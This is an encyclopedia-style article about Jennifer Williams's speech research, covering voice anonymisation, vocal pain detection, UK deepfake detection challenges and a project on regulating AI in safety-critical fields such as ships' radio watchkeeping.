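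In *Anonymizing Speaker Voices*, Williams, Pizzi and colleagues (2024) looked at differences between speakers. They compared automatic similarity scores with a large A/B listening test, in which people compare pairs of clips. They also sorted speakers into sheep, goats, lambs and wolves, adapting these traditional speech research categories to anonymised speech. In the traditional scheme, sheep cause a recognition system no special trouble, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to imitate and wolves are good at passing for others.

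An average score can hide these differences. A system that disguises 95 people well and five badly may still score well overall. Test results also depend on which speakers the organisers choose, and Williams and colleagues suggested that their groups could influence that choice.

Machine tests can overstate how well anonymisation protects a speaker, even when the attacker is a machine. In *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues point out that both anonymisation methods and the usual verification systems concentrate on timbre, the characteristic tone of a voice. Such tests can miss identifying cues in the speaker's rhythm and intonation, so a poor score from a verification system shows only that this system failed to recognise the speaker.

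### Detecting pain from speech

The TAME Pain project aimed to build an early version of a tool that would help clinicians use signs in a patient's voice to choose pain relief. Doctors usually ask patients how much pain they are in, which is difficult when a patient has had a stroke or has trouble communicating for other reasons. Eike Schneiders, the project's co-principal investigator, lists its TAS Hub funding as £18,149.50 in *Selected projects*.

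For *Predicting Acute Pain Levels Implicitly from Vocal Features* (2024), Williams, Schneiders and colleagues recorded 15 British psychology students, 12 women and three men. Each student put a hand in water at 0 to 4°C for up to three minutes while reading sentences from a screen. They repeated the task with the other hand and with warm water for comparison. After every five sentences, the students rated their pain from 1 to 10, and the researchers applied that rating to those five sentences. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 1,690 utterances, totalling about 77 minutes.

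The researchers extracted 6,373 acoustic measurements from each utterance and condensed them to 45. They trained three kinds of classifier on 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. In one task the classifiers separated ratings of 1 to 3 ("no pain") from 4 to 10 ("pain"). In the other they separated mild (1 to 3), moderate (4 to 6) and severe (7 to 10) pain. The table gives micro-averaged F1 scores, which here equal the percentage of utterances classified correctly.

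| Classifier | Pain or no pain, women | Pain or no pain, everyone | Three levels, women | Three levels, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 78.0 | 73.8 | 70.6 | 67.3 |
| Logistic regression | 72.1 | 70.6 | 69.6 | 62.9 |
| Neural network | 78.3 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 68.4 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

These scores come from a test in which the same students could appear in both the training and test data. Neighbouring sentences also shared a pain rating, so the software may have learned how one person sounded during a particular minute. When Williams and colleagues tested it on speakers who were not in the training data, it did not generalise well. A hospital would face that situation with each new patient. Random guessing is also a weak comparison because the ratings were unevenly distributed, so always choosing the most common rating would have scored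 higher.

The students in the experiment were healthy and could read aloud, but the tool is meant partly for patients who struggle to communicate. Pain from cold water may also affect the voice differently from pain after surgery. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that speech carries some information about a known speaker's reported pain.

The team then collected more data at the University of Texas at Austin. Dao, Schneiders and colleagues (2025) released *TAME Pain*, which contains 7,039 labelled utterances from 51 people, about 311 minutes of audio. The balance of men and women was much better, with 26 women, 22 men and three non-binary participants, but the average age was only 21. One researcher did most of the annotation, knowing the pain ratings. Dao and colleagues called the collection the largest of its kind in their journal article about it, *TAME Pain data release*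 (2025). Other researchers have since used the data in *Pain Level Classification from Speech Using GRU-Mixer Architecture with Log-Mel Spectrogram Features*.

In the dataset's declaration of interests, Williams states that her part-time job at MyVoice AI ended in February 2024. She is a lead inventor on two pending patents, assigned to the company, for identifying people by voice. According to the declaration, the patents are unrelated to the pain research. They are closer to her anonymisation project, which tests voice disguises against voice identification technology.

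Williams and colleagues warned that someone could misuse pain detection to guide torture or abuse. The dataset contains real voices, so it also raises the privacy problem that recurs in her other work. Participants agreed in writing to public sharing, and researchers must register and sign an agreement to get the files. Disguising the voices would give more protection but might distort the signs of pain. In *Perceptual Implications of Automatic Anonymization in Pathological Speech*, Tayebi Arasteh, Afza and colleagues (2025) tested with ten listeners how such processing changes the way people hear medical speech, a question they described as still understudied.

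## Government deepfake tests and work on AI regulation

Williams has entered two government challenges on detecting audio deepfakes, which attribute words to people who never said them. She has also worked on how regulators should test AI.

### How convincing cloned voices are

In her September 2023 conversation with Riley, Williams said that one technique needed only three to five seconds of speech to clone a voice. She thought the clone would probably get past some banks' security checks but would not convince the speaker's mother. Simple sentences could already be faked, she said, but a really good fake would also need the person's mannerisms and disfluencies, such as pauses and restarts, which are hard to copy. She added that there was probably enough of her own voice on YouTube to make a deepfake of her.

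Later experiments have mostly tested listeners who don't know the speaker, and who are fairly easy to fool. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from their answers to two prompts. When listeners heard a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, they took them for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. The typical listener made that judgement for only 11 per cent of pairs of similar-sounding but different people, so listeners were not simply answering "same" every time. A second group judged single clips and correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices.

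Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found an even smaller gap in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). In one experiment, listeners labelled 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real voices as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, and they edited breaths, stutters and hesitations out of the recordings. The editing removed some of the cues Williams expected a mother to notice. Barrington and colleagues' listeners were more accurate with longer and unscripted clips, which fits her explanation. She may still be right about a long conversation with a close relative, but a short call gives the relative much less speech to judge.

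In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played 172 people recordings from Lavan's study and showed them real and synthetic faces. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy for faces but not for voices. According to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not improve their answers.

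Williams described the speaker verification software that UK banks use as a model of the caller's vocal tract, which works rather like a fingerprint. A cloned voice only has to match that model to pass. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that cloned voices also substantially degrade the speaker identification systems that forensic laboratories use, and describes reliable detection as largely unresolved.

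### The Home Office challenges

In 2024 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, ran a Deepfake Detection Challenge with the Accelerated Capability Environment, a government unit that brings in outside technical expertise. The unit describes the challenge in *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). After workshops with policy advisers, industry and academics, the organisers issued five problem statements in May and gave entrants access to more than two million media items. On 17 July, six shortlisted teams presented their work to over 200 people from across government at the Ministry of Sound, a London nightclub. One of the six was Safe and Sound, from the University of Southampton.

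*UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge*, a trade press article from Biometric Update, reports 17 submissions and lists Southampton among those that went on to benchmark testing and user trials. Wood (2025), writing on behalf of Naimuri, another finalist, gave a similar account in *Pioneering Deepfake Detection* and listed child sexual exploitation, disinformation and audio manipulation among the subjects of the trials.

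The OECD's biography of Williams credits her with leading "a winning Southampton team entry", but the organisers named no winner in their account. Her University of Southampton staff profile, *Doctor Jennifer Williams*, does not list the challenge among her prizes. "Winning" may refer to the entry's selection for further testing. It is safer to call Southampton one of six finalists whose entry went on to trials.

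Neither the team's method nor an accuracy figure appears to be public, so the entry is harder to judge than her 2019 replay detector, which had a published equal error rate of 9.15 per cent. Even with a figure like that, a police force could not tell how useful a detector was. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 recordings are fake and a detector makes each kind of error 9.15 per cent of the time. It would catch about 91 fakes but also flag about 906 genuine recordings, so only one alarm in eleven would be correct. User trials can show whether investigators could work with that many false alarms.

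For the 2026 challenge, the organisers planned more benchmark tests and a live event in January based on realistic scenarios. The University of York's *York forensic speech science team commended at Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) describes an event at Microsoft's London offices, where four York researchers worked closely with Williams's Southampton team. York received commendations for explainability and collaboration, and the article mentions no award for Southampton. The university says the partnership showed that human analysis and software work well together, but it gives no scores, so it is unclear how much the combination added.

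Explainability matters because a court needs to know why an examiner thinks a recording is fake. A detector's score alone gives a defence lawyer little to question. The University of York notes on its project page *Deepfakes as forensic evidence* that forensic analysts have no established method for checking whether a recording is a deepfake. It adds that defendants can claim, with increasing plausibility, that a genuine recording is synthetic.

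### A three-country project on regulation

In her project for Responsible AI UK, Williams moved from detecting fakes to the wider question of how regulators can check AI in safety-critical systems. She and her partners, Peng Wei at George Washington University and Zena Assaad at the Australian National University, chose to focus on aerospace, shipping and communications. The University of Southampton's *RAI UK International Partnership* describes a plan to use case studies to find technical and regulatory gaps and propose solutions. The official project page gives the dates as 1 March 2024 to 31 July 2025, though Williams's slides had put the end in late 2025.

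The team held workshops in Washington in September 2024, Canberra in March 2025 and London on 11 June 2025. Tufts University lists the March workshop in Sydney, but the project page lists a specific venue at the Australian National University in Canberra. Williams's slides from March 2025 also listed the June workshop in Canberra, but her later account places it in London.

The summary of the Washington workshop calls for two approaches to AI safety. One builds knowledge within a sector, as the US aviation regulator does with its AI safety roadmap. The other starts from general evaluation methods, such as those of the national standards agency.

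Williams argued in *AI Regulation Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the rules for ships in international waters must still hold when fully autonomous vessels sail there. The Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade body, objects that these rules suit conventionally crewed ships and that uncrewed ones pose different risks. In its view, regulators can't apply the existing certification requirements without adapting them.

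These positions differ less than they seem to. A ship can have the same duty to respond to distress calls with or without an officer at the radio, but different evidence is needed to show that it can respond without one. Williams also wanted to identify where existing rules fall short when AI is involved. The University of York's *Autonomous maritime safety* describes growing use of goal-based standards, which specify the result but not the method. The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships uses them. But many people in the industry are unfamiliar with such standards and have little guidance, which has delayed approval even for trials.

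### Testing an AI radio watch

The project's maritime case study was AI that keeps watch on ships' radio. A watchkeeper listens for distress calls, warnings and messages to the ship, and answers when necessary. Williams compared the AI version to cognitive radio, which detects busy frequencies and adjusts its own frequency use accordingly. An AI watchkeeper must also respond in language, cope with more varied conditions and work with older equipment. The team planned to discuss the project's case studies with Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

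Her slides give only this outline, but a regulator would need to test whether the software gets critical details right, as this invented distress call shows: "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday. This is yacht Kestrel, fifteen miles south of Portland Bill. We are sinking. Four people on board." If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it still gets 19 of the 20 words right. That is more accurate than the commercial speech recogniser in Williams's doctoral tests was on natural speech, but the error would send rescuers 35 miles too far south.

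| Part of the job | Possible failure | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the call | Noise or another transmission hides it | Play calls at falling signal strength, with and without interference |
| Understanding it | The software mishears a number or an unfamiliar accent | Score positions and ship names separately, using speakers of many languages |
| Judging urgency | It treats a distress call as routine talk | Hide a few distress calls in many hours of ordinary traffic |
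| Replying | The other crew can't understand or receive the answer | Use old and new radios and crews with different first languages |
| Checking the source | It acts on a replayed or synthetic voice | Include recordings of both among genuine calls |
| Alerting people | The crew misses or ignores the alert | Run trials with a real crew on a long, quiet watch |

Showing that the system seldom misses a distress call would take many test calls. If it misses a fraction p of calls, its chance of catching all of n independent test calls is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 test calls without a miss. Distress calls are rare, so a ship is unlikely to receive that many real ones, and much of the evidence would have to come from recordings and simulation. These would need to resemble conditions at sea, and one lesson of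 the 2024 deepfake challenge was that detectors need training data that reflects real use.

The regulator would also have to test the software and the crew together. If each missed 5 per cent of calls and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one call in 400. But if the crew stopped listening because the software was running, the ship would miss one in 20, and perhaps more if false alarms had also led the crew to ignore real ones.

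Williams wanted the project to measure the difference in performance between people working alone and people working with AI. She wrote that AI should meet a high standard but that "the goal is not necessarily human-like performance". Software can monitor several channels for days without tiring, while a person may be better at deciding what to do about a confused or suspicious message. Testing only whether the software listened like an officer would miss both differences. Human performance is still a useful baseline, because a regulator needs to know whether replacing or assisting the officer makes the ship less safe.

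The case relates to Williams's speech research because it involves the risk of fake calls. As part of the project, Tufts students Dharva Khambholia and Zhou Zhou created a synthetic speech dataset for anti-spoofing, with Shuo Zhang and Williams as advisers. Developers need examples of fake speech to train and test detectors. Tufts doesn't give the dataset's size, say where to download it, or report any results from using it.

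Williams had also promised regulators a toolkit that would include advice on designing tests to establish baselines for AI, drawing lessons from other regulators and taking account of cultural differences in safety assessment. By June 2026 the project page listed only summaries of the Washington and Canberra workshops as outputs. RAi UK's annual report (2025) lists a white paper on frameworks and toolkits for responsible AI, but that came from a workshop with another programme, Confiance.ai. No published toolkit has been found, though the team may have given material to regulators privately.

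### Human rights and military advantage

Williams told the Royal Society meeting in March 2025 that discussion of AI regulation and safety was beginning to "tire". In her slides, she complained of "analysis, criticism, and abstraction of the same old ideas" and proposed international conversations as a remedy. It is hard to tell whether the criticism applies to her own project because so little of its analysis is public. At least one theme on her list, anticipatory regulation, was not new, as researchers were writing about "anticipatory governance" by 2014. Working through a specific job such as radio watchkeeping is a more promising answer to her complaint about abstraction, because people then have to decide what counts as a failure.

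The same slides describe regulation as a social and technical problem rooted in human rights. They also commit the project to "protecting military advantage while being publicly forthright" and align it with the second part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. That part covers advanced military technology.

These aims can conflict. People whose safety or rights depend on a system have good reason to want its weaknesses made public. If a radio watchkeeper fails under a certain kind of interference, civilian crews need to know so they can plan for it, but publishing the details could show an enemy how to block a naval version.

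One compromise would give regulators the full test results and the public a summary. Civilian crews would then have to trust a regulator whose evidence they could not check. Another would be to study civilian problems that resemble military ones, which researchers could discuss openly. Williams mentions "proxy problems" in her slides, which may mean something like this, and lists the relationship between civilian and military regulation as a theme for later analysis. She does not explain there which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

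### The white paper response and later statements

Earlier, in 2023, Williams was one of 14 named authors of the TAS Hub's *AI regulation*, a response to the UK government's white paper on a "pro-innovation" approach. The individual sections are unsigned, so the arguments belong to the group.

The group wanted stronger transparency for automated decisions that directly affect people's lives or livelihoods. It said people needed to know both that an algorithm had made a decision and why, including the factors the algorithm had used, so that they could challenge it. The group cited Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which a faulty income calculation led to A$1.2 billion in wrongly issued debt notices and a A$1.8 billion settlement. It also acknowledged a difficulty with explanations, since in the hub's own research people's differing levels of expertise could make performance worse.

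The group proposed a central, easy way to report problems with AI, similar to the Yellow Card scheme that Britain's medicines regulator uses for side effects and faulty devices. In the radio case, one crew might blame a missed call on bad reception, but reports from 20 ships could reveal a software fault. Somebody would first have to notice the missed calls, so the group's request for systematic monitoring matters too. They argued that relying on individuals to complain or sue puts the burden on people who may lack money or legal help.

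Regulators at a TAS Hub workshop in May 2023 had reported a shortage of technical experts on AI. The group therefore doubted that the government's planned regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new products, would work well without more recruitment. For example, someone has to be able to judge whether 3,000 simulated distress calls are realistic.

The response also urged the government to move away from light-touch regulation of large general-purpose AI models and to require safety reviews before release. Two years later, Williams's slides described her project as aligned with the government's "pro-innovation" approach. The response was a joint statement and the slides presented a publicly funded project, so they are not good evidence of how strict she personally thinks regulation should be, or of a change in her views.

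*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, Responsible AI UK's September 2025 evidence to Parliament's human rights committee, called for rules specific to safety-critical fields such as healthcare and aviation. The subject overlaps with Williams's project, but she was not an author. Sarah Kiden, Yazdanpanah and six colleagues wrote the evidence, and Kiden presented it to the committee in October.

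Her later public comments have been mainly about voices. CCAIS's *BBC interview on deepfakes* (2024) reports that she told the children's news programme Newsround how easy deepfakes are to make, what harm they can do and how the technology could help disabled people. In May 2026 she gave an online talk, the European Association for Biometrics' *Voices That Lie* (2026), on the responsibilities of institutions whose research can serve both attackers and defenders. A dataset of fake speech, like the one from Tufts, is an example of such research. The speaker biography for the talk confirms that she is ISCA's elected secretary-general.

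In 2023 Williams told Riley that audio AI was "not regulated" when asked about recreating the voices of people who can no longer speak. Data protection law already covered recordings of identifiable people, so she probably meant that there were no specific rules for cloned voices. Performers are still asking for such rules. In August 2026 more than 80 of them backed a call for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to make ownership of one's voice a legal right (The News International, *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning*, 2026). The campaigners say it now takes about three seconds to clone a voice convincingly.
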